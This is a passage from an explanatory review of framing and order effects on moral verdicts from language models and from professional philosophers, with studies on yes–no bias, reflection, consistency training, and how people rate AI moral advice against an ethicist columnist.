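which runs from −1 if the model always says "no" to +1 if it always says "yes". The model's stance on the action is A − O. Adding the same number of "yes" answers to both questions changes the bias but not the stance.

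The next step is to change "yes or no" to "no or yes", which moves "no" from last place to first. If b₁ is the bias with the usual order and b₂ the bias with the reversed order, then

word pull = (b₁ + b₂)/2

position pull = (b₁ − b₂)/2.

Adding the two gives b₁, the bias that a researcher would measure by using only the usual order.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions that ended with "yes or no", a bias (b₁) of −0.91. Most of this came from a pull toward the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest from a pull toward the last option (−0.21). Reversing the order reversed the position pull, so b₂ was −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, or about 25% "yes". People who fill in written surveys tend to favor early options instead.

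The bias also equals the share of question pairs answered "yes" twice minus the share answered "no" twice. Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.91 therefore means that it answered "no" both to approving and to opposing in at least 91% of pairs. If exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes", at least 45% of its answers were wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong considers about that error rate incompatible with justified belief.

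These figures rest on incomplete data. Sonnet 4.5 often failed to give a usable answer, and Huang could compare all four versions in only 43% of the planned sets. A judge who says "no" twice might also have no firm view and honestly neither approve nor oppose, and that possibility needs to be ruled out.

Changing the labels helps to test whether a model favors a verdict or just its letter or position. Huang told the models to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and swapped the meanings in other versions. Combining both verbs, both meanings and both orders produces eight versions of each question. A model that favors the letter A will give as many "yes" verdicts as "no" verdicts, since A means each equally often, and a preference for the last option balances out in the same way. Any remaining imbalance is a pull toward the verdict itself.

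For Sonnet 4.5, this verdict pull was only +0.04. If the model had been answering "no" to express neutrality, it should have kept choosing whichever letter meant "no". The small pull suggests that it favored the printed word "no" itself, although only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had enough usable answers for the test.

A small total bias can hide a large verdict pull. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna's yes–no bias was only −0.08, so it would look almost unbiased on a standard test. But when the answers were labelled with letters, its verdict pull was +0.42. It chose the answer meaning "yes" about 71% of the time, and in at least 42% of pairs it both approved of and opposed the same action. The pull was positive in all 15 of Huang's tests of this model, which used different labels and reasoning settings, and ranged from +0.16 to +0.42.

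However, Luna's verdict pull depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the pull fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too little to distinguish from zero. The larger figure may therefore reflect how Luna handles those two verbs more than a general tendency to agree.

An earlier version of Huang's study, which did not include Luna, found almost no verdict pull in any of the leading models it tested, but did find a pull in two small open models. A pull toward the verdict is therefore possible, but it does not seem to be the usual cause of yes–no bias.

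### Why hard dilemmas show more bias

As with the Reddit conflicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote, presentation makes the most difference when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model supports an action:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)).

Here θ is the model's stance, from −1 for firm opposition to +1 for firm support. The framing susceptibility, m, is how far the wording shifts that stance, added for one version and subtracted for the other. s determines how abruptly the model moves from rejecting actions to supporting them as its stance rises. When s is small, even a mild preference produces almost the same verdict every time.

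Suppose m is 0.10 and s is 0.15, close to the values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier version of the study. At a stance of 0, the model supports the action 66% of the time under one wording and 34% under the other. At a stance of 0.6, the figures are 99% and 97%. The wording shifts the model's leaning by the same amount in both cases, but in the second its preference is strong enough that its answers barely change.

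A model's average bias therefore depends on which dilemmas researchers choose, and a set of easy cases can make a susceptible model look robust. But a model can be undecided without showing a large bias. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 mini was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the word "no" had little or no detectable effect on it.

### Ratings, free text and reasoning

The models were much more consistent when they rated actions than when they answered yes or no. Huang asked how morally acceptable each option was in 24 versions of the question, which combined two scales, three wordings, both scale directions, and either the action or its alternative. On a scale from −1 to +1, stances on the same dilemma typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions. Within each configuration, stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 points available,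 so they varied far more between dilemmas than between versions.

In the typical configuration, inconsistency between repeated answers to the same wording accounted for only about 10% of the variation between versions, so repeating an identical question would have revealed little of this variation.

A small spread can also be misleading. Ratings from Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model from NVIDIA that Huang tested separately, varied little between versions partly because the model rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint.

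Huang also asked most of the models to say in their own words what they would do, and used two AI systems to classify 23,035 of these answers. The two systems agreed on 99.3% of the answers both scored, and both found a clear decision in 97.5%. The decisions correlated strongly with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas (median 0.87), and equally strongly with their yes–no answers once Huang averaged those across the opposing versions. A model with a large yes–no bias can therefore still have fairly stable moral views, but a single yes–no question may not reveal them.

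Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's bias toward zero by 0.70. Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.22 at the high one. These improvements are large, but Luna still favored answers meaning "yes", and reasoning increased Nemotron's bias.

A model does not always reason when its settings allow it to. At the low reasoning setting, Luna produced no reasoning for 60.5% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 96.5%. A study that compares settings without checking whether the models reasoned could easily underestimate the effect of reasoning.

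### How this changes the first comparison

Cheung and colleagues found that models answer "no" too often. Huang's results show that in most of the newer models this bias came from the answer's wording and position, which makes it doubtful that the models are inclined to reject whatever someone proposes. Some models also showed little bias, with no single effect larger than about 0.06 for either Gemini model or for GPT-5.5 with the most reasoning.

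The size of the bias also depends on the questions. In the earlier version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a yes–no bias of −0.32 with "approve" and "oppose", but only −0.12 with Cheung and colleagues' own questions. Averaging over the two orders in which the options were printed changed the −0.12 to +0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.16. Option order could therefore account for the whole bias for that model and those questions.

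Huang did not test the four models from the original study, so their bias toward "no" might have a different mix of causes. The new results also do not explain the omission bias, which concerns whether an option requires action, not how the answers are printed. And getting opposite advice after reversing a question is still a practical problem for the person asking, even if it results from a bias toward a word rather than a verdict.

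Wording also affected people. Huang calculates from Cheung and colleagues' data that rewording shifted people's choices by about 12 percentage points on average, though not toward "no". The original comparison is good evidence that people lacked the models' yes–no bias, but it does not show that people's answers were stable.

### Responses to facts that matter

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared how people and models respond to morally relevant changes. They tested 22 models on 302 scenarios in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

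They changed the scenarios in up to three ways. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, some vividly described the suffering it would relieve, and some replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. To prevent other framing effects from distorting the results, they averaged each model's answers over three forms of the question and both orders of the options.

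Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, willingness rose by 8.3 points when the text spelled out the benefits, 10.5 when it described suffering, and 12.2 when it involved someone close. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits, which had the least effect on people.

These shifts are not clear evidence of unreliability. Sauter and Schirmer regard all three kinds of change as morally relevant. The case is strongest for family, since many people think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Vivid descriptions are harder to classify. A reader may learn from "terrified screams" how much someone is suffering, but if the reader already knew, the phrase adds only emotional force, and any change of verdict would be a framing effect.

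Sauter and Schirmer did not measure the effect of irrelevant changes to the same scenarios, so it is hard to tell how much of a shift came from the new facts and how much any rewording would have caused. Huang's estimate of 12 points for people suggests that rewording could matter a good deal, although it comes from different dilemmas.

Models that agreed more with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily respond more like them when the scenarios were changed. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original scenarios, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%. But across scenarios, the effects of added benefits and added suffering on OpenHermes correlated more strongly with the effects on people (0.52 and 0.61) than did those on GPT-4o Mini (0.40 and 0.50).

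The human estimates behind these correlations are imprecise. Each participant saw one version of a scenario, so with four versions, only about 33 people would have judged each version even if everyone answered all 20 scenarios. When opinion is evenly divided, two groups of that size typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance. This makes it hard to tell which scenarios affected people most, and it would weaken the correlation even for a model that responded exactly as people do.

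### One model or many people?

Identical questions don't guarantee a fair comparison between people and models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions and answer options that people had received, but acknowledged that the order and labels of the options might influence the models. If the format affects models but not people, the two can appear to disagree about morality when they only respond differently to the format.

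The percentages also mean different things. A 60% approval rate among people usually reflects disagreement between individuals who each answered once, whereas the same rate for a model is how often one judge approves over repeated runs. Sauter and Schirmer combined their 132 participants into a single "survey respondent" so that they could apply the same calculations to people and models, but this average respondent may not resemble any actual participant.

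Huang notes that people often split almost evenly on dilemmas where a model gave nearly the same answer every time. An even split might mean that everyone was undecided, or that half were firmly in favor and half firmly against. Each person answered only once, so it is impossible to tell which from the data. In a test of consistency, a model is more like one person than a population, so the natural comparison would be with individuals in a within-subject experiment.

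Comparing averages can even give the wrong ranking. Suppose 100 people answer a question and its reverse, and 20 contradict themselves by saying "no" twice and another 20 by saying "yes" twice. Their average yes–no bias is zero because the two groups cancel out, although 40% of them were inconsistent. A model that says "no" twice on 20% of dilemmas and is otherwise consistent has a bias of 20 points but contradicts itself half as often.

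The reported gaps of 4.6 points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for models therefore show that the models' errors were more one-sided, but not necessarily that the models contradicted themselves more. Some results, though, are too extreme to explain this way. For people to be as inconsistent as Sonnet 4.5 was when run without reasoning, at least 91% of their answers would have to conflict, and nothing in the human experiments suggests a rate that high.

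A model with little average bias can still give contradictory advice about a particular case. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Cheung and colleagues' questions, its bias after balancing the order was close to zero overall but as large as 0.5 in either direction on individual dilemmas. In the same early version of Huang's study, between 15% and 50% of dilemmas, depending on the model, had at least two equivalent versions that produced opposite majority verdicts. These percentages are not switching rates, because dozens of versions give more chances for a conflicting pair than two would.

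One-sided errors are a problem in themselves because asking again is less likely to correct them. If people's mistakes go in different directions, someone who consults several friends may hear conflicting answers and think harder about the problem. But someone who asks one model the same yes–no question several times will often get the same answer, as will other users who phrase it similarly.

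## Do expertise, reflection or training for consistency reduce the effects?

A person or model that shows framing effects may still deserve trust if it can notice and correct them. Someone who knows that reading Footbridge first makes them judge Switch more harshly could think through the cases in the other order before deciding. If people can do this and models cannot, a critic could reject the models' judgments and keep the human ones, even if framing initially affects both equally.

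Philosophers have developed one version of this idea, the expertise defense. Most early experiments on framing tested students or members of the public. Rini gives a common analogy in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, which is that nobody distrusts mathematicians just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series. Perhaps moral philosophers, who spend years thinking about cases like Switch, are similarly free of the public's weaknesses. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that this defense works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

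Rini adds that philosophers' expertise might instead lie in recognizing and discarding distorted reactions, even if their first reactions are as easy to distort as anyone's. John Rawls recommended something like this in 1951, when he proposed building moral theories only on judgments that are confident and stable.

Even if the expertise defense succeeds, it applies only to the judgments of philosophers, a small profession. Studying philosophers is still useful, because if years of practice with these same cases do not reduce framing effects, brief advice to think carefully seems unlikely to help anyone else.

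### Order effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers pairs of cases in different orders. Some pairs resembled Footbridge and Switch. Others concerned moral luck, such as whether drunk driving is more blameworthy when it happens to kill someone, or compared actions with omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer them one's own. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups, and no smaller in philosophers with a PhD who specialized or claimed competence in ethics.

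According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 73% of the philosophers gave the two trolley cases the same rating when the Footbridge case came first, compared with 54% when the Switch case came first. As in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, disapproval of pushing carried over to diverting the trolley.

At the end, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is the usual justification for treating the two cases differently, because the man's body stops the trolley in Footbridge, while the death in Switch is only a side effect. Among the philosophers, 62% endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first and 46% if they had read Footbridge first.

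Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports a much larger shift when the orders of two pairs of cases pushed ratings in the same direction. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of philosophers when the order of both the trolley and the moral luck cases encouraged unequal ratings, but by only 28% when both orders encouraged equal ratings. At least 42% would have answered differently under the other arrangement. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

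Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers often choose principles to rationalize verdicts they have already reached. Revising a principle to fit one's judgments about cases is a respectable method in ethics, but it allows a framing effect on those judgments to influence the principle too. Under Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, people can trust a moral intuition once they have confirmed it by inference from other beliefs. But if the order of two cases can change which principle seems right, checking an intuition against that principle is not an independent test.

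The result for the doctrine also avoids an objection that Horne and Livengood raise against most experiments on order, which is that a person may learn something from the first case that properly affects their view of the second. All the philosophers had read both trolley cases before they considered the doctrine, so they had the same information.

### Time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other trolley case, either Footbridge or a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Participants then chose between programs in a version of the disease problem and in a similar problem about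 a nuclear meltdown. One problem was worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first compared with 49 for everyone else. They were also less likely to give the two trolley cases the same rating (39% compared with 54%). Reflection therefore changed their judgments but did not reduce the order effect.

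| Response | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who rated the two cases equally, 2012 | 54% | 73% |
| All participants who rated Footbridge and Switch equally, 2015 | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who rated the trapdoor case and Switch equally, 2015 | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specializing in ethics who rated the two cases equally, 2015 | 26% | 56% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
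| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect, 2015 | 59% | 62% |

The wording effect was just as persistent. On the first of the two problems they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. At least 47% of the philosophers would have changed their answer with the wording. If the choice has a right answer, each of them would be wrong under one of the two wordings, so the philosophers' average error rate would be at least about 24%.

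Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the philosophers can be defended on the grounds that they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If the wordings had simply conveyed different facts, they should have had the same effect whichever problem came first. But answers to the second problem moved toward those that people gave when they saw the opposite wording first. People seem to have partly stuck with their first choice, so the wording of the first problem also affected their answer to the second.

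Philosophers who were familiar with framing effects, or who claimed expertise in them, showed effects as large as other philosophers did. In the table, specialists in ethics appear unusually sensitive to the order of the trolley cases, but only 99 of them contributed to that comparison, and the difference from other philosophers could be due to chance. These subgroups were also small enough that the study might have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

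The order effect on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear in the second study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest this may be because that study omitted the moral luck cases, placed the disease problems before the question about the doctrine, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

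The study shows that deliberately pausing to think for a minute or two did not help. It does not show whether longer reflection would, such as the months a philosopher might spend on a paper, during which colleagues could raise objections.

### Can philosophers tell which of their views are stable?

Rini objects that philosophers and the public were doing different tasks. A philosopher who has taught the trolley cases for years should be able to report a remembered opinion instead of forming a new one, and the order of two cases should not change that memory. Since order did affect the answers, some of the philosophers probably had no settled opinion about the cases, or their opinion changed from one occasion to the next. Rini considers this harmless as long as they know it and do not rely on those intuitions in their work.

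In the 2015 study, 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable view about the trolley problem and the doctrine before taking part, but the order effect was no smaller among them. Philosophers therefore seem to be poor at identifying by introspection which of their views are stable, which would prevent them from discarding the unstable ones.

In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Rini replied that people may be reluctant to describe a professional opinion as unstable. A better test would recruit philosophers who use a particular intuition in their work and consider it reliable. Schwitzgebel expected that philosophers who have published several articles on trolley problems would give the same answers in either order, but he had no evidence for this.

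The group results are compatible with most philosophers being unaffected by any one manipulation. Schwitzgebel thinks even a 20% chance that each judgment is unstable is worrying when an argument depends on a series of judgments. With five independent judgments, the chance that at least one is unstable would be 67%.

### Which effects do experts show?

Tobia and colleagues tested whether it matters who performs the action. In Nadelhoffer and Feltz's trolley experiment and in the case of Jim and the captives, students were more willing to approve of the killing, or to consider it obligatory, when someone else had to do it. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern:

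| Judgment | Group | When "you" act | When someone else acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory to shoot one captive | Students | 19% | 53% |
| Obligatory to shoot one captive | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley | Students | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

If these results are correct, philosophers' intuitions differ from students' but are no less sensitive to the change of person. A defender of expertise might reply that philosophers have better motives than Jim, or a stronger duty to take on hard moral tasks. Tobia and colleagues answer that the defender would have to show both that philosophers believe this about themselves and that it is true.

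But the experiments were small, with 62 philosophers in the first and 49 in the second, divided between two versions. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found no effect of this kind in either philosophers or lay people. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, regards the earlier result as disconfirmed, so it should not count for much against philosophers or anyone else.

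Horvath and Wiegmann tested four other effects. One scenario, Focus, resembles Switch. A shark is swimming toward five people, and Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Another scenario was a version of the disease problem. The remaining two concerned the influence of an irrelevant extra option and mental accounting, in which people treat equal gains or losses differently depending on how they group them.

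With the five scenarios combined, framing significantly affected both moral philosophers and lay people. The average effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference could be due to chance. The disease problem produced the largest effect, and the only clearly significant one in philosophers. Lay people showed clear effects in that scenario and in Focus. By a more lenient statistical standard, three of the five effects were significant in philosophers and four in lay people.

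This modestly supports the expertise defense. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ, and Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the result for Focus would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. They argue that even if the advantage is real, nobody could have predicted without experiments which effects expertise would reduce. A philosopher who claimed to be immune to a particular effect would have to test for it.

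Horvath reports similar results from a 2019 experiment in which Guido Löhr asked philosophers and lay people about a hypothetical machine that could give someone a lifetime of pleasant but artificial experiences. The philosophers answered different versions of the question more consistently, but 29% of them still contradicted themselves.

According to Horvath, experts might have far better intuitions overall, as chess masters do, or they might merely be less vulnerable to irrelevant influences. A typical international master loses fewer than one game in a hundred to an average club player. Chess masters also show some order effects, but their intuitions about a position are still far more trustworthy than an amateur's. If moral philosophers were that much better than laypeople at moral judgment, some sensitivity to superficial features such as order or wording would hardly matter.

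Horvath finds little evidence of either kind of expertise. Philosophers' verdicts on well-known cases usually resemble those of lay people, while a chess master's judgments differ dramatically from a beginner's. Chess players also get quick, reliable feedback on thousands of positions. Moral philosophers have no equivalent, since there is no agreed way to check whether a verdict about Footbridge is correct. For the same reason, the experiments can show that philosophers' judgments are similar to lay people's and are still affected by framing, but they cannot show directly that philosophers judge no better.

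### Comparing two dilemmas at once

Another possible remedy is to make people confront a potential inconsistency. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which participants considered two dilemmas either separately or together. The first experiment recruited Americans and others online. One group read that they could divert a runaway boxcar away from three workers and toward one. Another group could save five workers by opening a trapdoor and dropping a man onto the track. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to act in only one, or could do nothing.

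Of those who saw only the first case, 75.5% would divert the boxcar, and of those who saw only the second, 41% would drop the man. When people saw the cases together, diverting the boxcar became the least popular choice, at 18.1%, while 45% would drop the man and 37.2% would do neither.

Barak-Corren and colleagues explain this with three principles. The first is to save as many lives as possible, which supports dropping the man because that saves five people instead of three. The second is not to kill anyone, which supports doing nothing. The third is the doctrine of double effect, which permits diverting the boxcar but not using the man's body to stop it. The researchers argue that comparing the cases leads people to look for a principle they can state and defend, and that few people can state the third. In a later experiment without the option of doing nothing, most people preferred the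 action that saved more lives.

The first two principles treat the cases alike, so the researchers describe the change as an increase in moral consistency. It is less clear that it is an improvement, because the answer depends on which principle is right. For the separate cases, the second column below averages the share of people who gave the correct answer to each:

| If this principle is right | Correct in separate cases | Correct when comparing |
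|---|---|---|
| Save as many lives as possible | 58% | 45% |
| Do not kill anyone | 42% | 37% |
| Do not kill anyone as a means | 67% | 18% |

Someone guessing would be right half the time in the separate cases but only a third of the time in the comparison, so we should expect some decline in accuracy. Relative to guessing, the comparison helped slightly if either of the first two principles is right. If the doctrine of double effect is right, the comparison did serious harm, because it led people to abandon a distinction they had been drawing correctly. Few people can state the doctrine, but this does not count strongly against it, since most people also follow rules of grammar they could not state.

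These figures count the choices as moral verdicts, which is a simplification because participants were asked "What would you do?" It is also unclear how consistent the participants were. Each person in the third group made only one choice, and some may have dropped the man simply because five is more than three, without adopting a principle they would apply elsewhere. The two dilemmas also describe different situations, so the change between them is a framing effect only if the doctrine of double effect is wrong.

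### When consistency reduces error

There is similar uncertainty even when two versions of a case are clearly equivalent. If exactly one answer is right, a judge who changes one of two conflicting verdicts to match the other will end up with both right or both wrong.

Let r be the share of cases in which the judge removes a conflict, and g the share of those in which they settle on the right answer. Half the verdicts in these cases were wrong before, and 1 − g of them are wrong afterward. The judge's overall error rate therefore changes by

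r(1 − g) − r/2 = r(½ − g).

The error rate falls only if g exceeds one half. A judge who resolves conflicts by tossing a coin becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate, and one who usually picks the wrong answer becomes less accurate.

Participants in *Fallible but improvable* removed nearly half of their inconsistencies when they reconsidered, but this does not measure how often they settled on the right answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are a reason for caution, because people who make a second verdict match the first keep any error in the first.

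Withholding judgment is safer. A judge who gives no verdict whenever their answers to two equivalent versions of a case conflict avoids one error per pair, whichever answer is right, but leaves those cases undecided. This resembles the second kind of expertise that Rini describes. It requires considering both versions, because feeling that one's opinion is stable seems to be a poor guide to whether it is.

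### Training a model to argue well

Reasoning before answering is the closest thing models have to reflection, and its results are also mixed. It reduced yes–no bias in some of the models Huang tested and increased it in another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were less stable where models had checked their own conclusions.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* reports an attempt to improve a model's judgments by training it to argue well. Researchers at Google DeepMind took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfill together. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from an assigned ethical perspective, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then compared every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order.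 The training made the model more likely to produce arguments like the winners.

The researchers hoped better arguments would lead to better judgments. They tested the model on questions it had not seen in training. They also tried a simpler method, adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt without changing the model.

| Result | Original model | After training | With four chosen examples |
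|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous scenarios that changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice posts where the model accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Conflicts where the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Fables matched with the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training more than halved the order effect. If the model's other verdicts stayed the same, removing conflicts on 7.7% of scenarios could have changed the error rate by at most 3.9 percentage points in either direction, by the formula above. The researchers could not check whether it rose or fell, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous.

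The other measures give little reason to think that judgment improved. A model accepts a user's framing when it takes for granted premises in a request for advice that it should question. This makes the model more likely to show a framing effect, but is not itself one because it does not involve comparing two versions of the same request. The trained model's scores of its own answers showed an increase in this measure, and a larger model's scores of the same answers also showed an increase, of 4.3 points.

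The third measure is closer to a direct test, because it presents the model with the same conflict as told by each side. Before and after training, the model favored the narrator in both versions of nearly half the conflicts. The fall in accuracy on fables is harder to interpret, since choosing the moral of a story partly tests reading comprehension.

The training made the model more consistent on some questions about order, but less consistent when the researchers asked it to compare arguments written by people. The share of its preferences that changed with the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. The researchers suggest that a model trained to deliver verdicts learns to accept the premises it is given because that is the easiest way to reach a verdict. After training, the model also used "must" and "should" more often and offered fewer reasons and concessions, so its advice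 sounded firmer.

Adding examples to the prompt reduced the order effect more than training did. Even randomly chosen examples lowered it to 4.3%, which suggests that much of the effect came from unfamiliarity with the task rather than moral uncertainty. The four chosen examples also made the model less likely to side with the narrator, but much more likely to accept the framing. With them, it described 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5, so some of the added consistency may have come from the model declining to choose.

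The researchers trained only one small model, so larger ones might respond differently. But two variations on the training method had similar results. Both reduced the order effect about as much as the original method, and both left the model more inclined to side with the narrator. Anyone who tested these models only by reversing the options would think they had become more dependable and miss how readily they still agreed with whoever was asking.

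## Why is models' moral advice sometimes rated above an expert's, and what does that show?

Several studies have found that people rate a language model's moral advice at least as highly as an expert's. People can rate the advice this highly even though wording and order easily change models' verdicts, because they usually see one answer to one version of a dilemma and cannot tell whether the model would have answered another version differently.

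### Comparisons with a columnist and with students

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with ordinary Americans and then with an expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations of moral judgments as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by other people.

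The expert was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Nine hundred people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 of these dilemmas, without being told that AI had written any of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher on every measure except nuance, where the difference was not significant. Dillion and colleagues describe GPT-4o's advice as "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than Appiah's.

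Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had already compared GPT-4 with the same columnist and found no significant difference in how useful people found the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, report the results in full. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. They point out that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used.

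The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Some rated one piece of advice at a time on a seven-point scale. The model's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48), so any advantage for Appiah was probably no more than about a quarter of a point.

Other participants saw both replies and chose the model's as the more useful one 57% of the time. The online group chose it 60% of the time, the experts 56% and the students 51%, but only the online group's preference was statistically significant. Just eleven experts made these choices, so the true rate among experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

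Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, held GPT-4 to an easier standard, the answers of undergraduates. They asked GPT-4 and 68 students to explain why each of ten actions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, was or was not wrong. They paired GPT-4's first answer on each action with the best student answer, and 286 American adults compared each pair on ten qualities. The adults preferred GPT-4's answers on seven, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, and had no clear preference on compassion, emotionality or bias.

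The preference was widespread but not strong. On average, raters agreed with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than with the student, for example six pairs to four. In the robbery example, GPT-4 and the student both said the act was wrong, so raters were comparing explanations of the same verdict.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and researchers have mostly tested newer models in other ways. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with Reddit comments on 50 requests for advice about well-being. They preferred both models to the top-rated comment, even though they often recognized the models' advice as AI-generated. They also rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every measure, so a more capable model does not necessarily get higher ratings. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports scores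 on 14 criteria from three traditions in ethics. People averaged 74 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83 and GPT-5 averaged 89.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) compares models' answers with points listed by professional philosophers, so the scores do not depend on whether raters like the advice. The philosophers had written these lists for an earlier benchmark, MoReBench, to set out what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote free-form analyses of 100 of these dilemmas, they scored between 68% and 72%. When asked to write lists like the philosophers', they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than their free-form answers suggest.

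But this test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the points in its lists but scored only 54% in its free-form answers. A model may be able to list most of the relevant considerations without being good at weighing them. The lists also contain no verdicts, so they cannot show whether a model would give the same advice if someone reworded the dilemma.

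### Is it the style?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's high ratings to its style. GPT-4's passages were 25% longer than the students' on average (405 characters compared with 324), although Aharoni and colleagues had told it to be brief. When they later revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 70% of participants said the two differed in length, and 70% said they differed in word choice. GPT-4o's advice also contained more moral and positive language than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that this could explain part of its advantage but not all of it.

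Aharoni and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They chose not to match the lengths exactly because they wanted the model's answers to be typical of what users see. They also argue that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use an author's choice of words to work out what the author means. Finally, they point out that participants agreed more with the content of GPT-4's answers. This last point is not decisive, because fluent writing can also make people more likely to agree.

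Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which reduced the difference in style. Raters still liked its advice at least as much as Appiah's, so a model can match an expert's ratings without an obvious difference in style. But the researchers acknowledge that raters were judging the advice and the writing together. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch said that a writer can convince people that ethical advice is good through persuasion alone.

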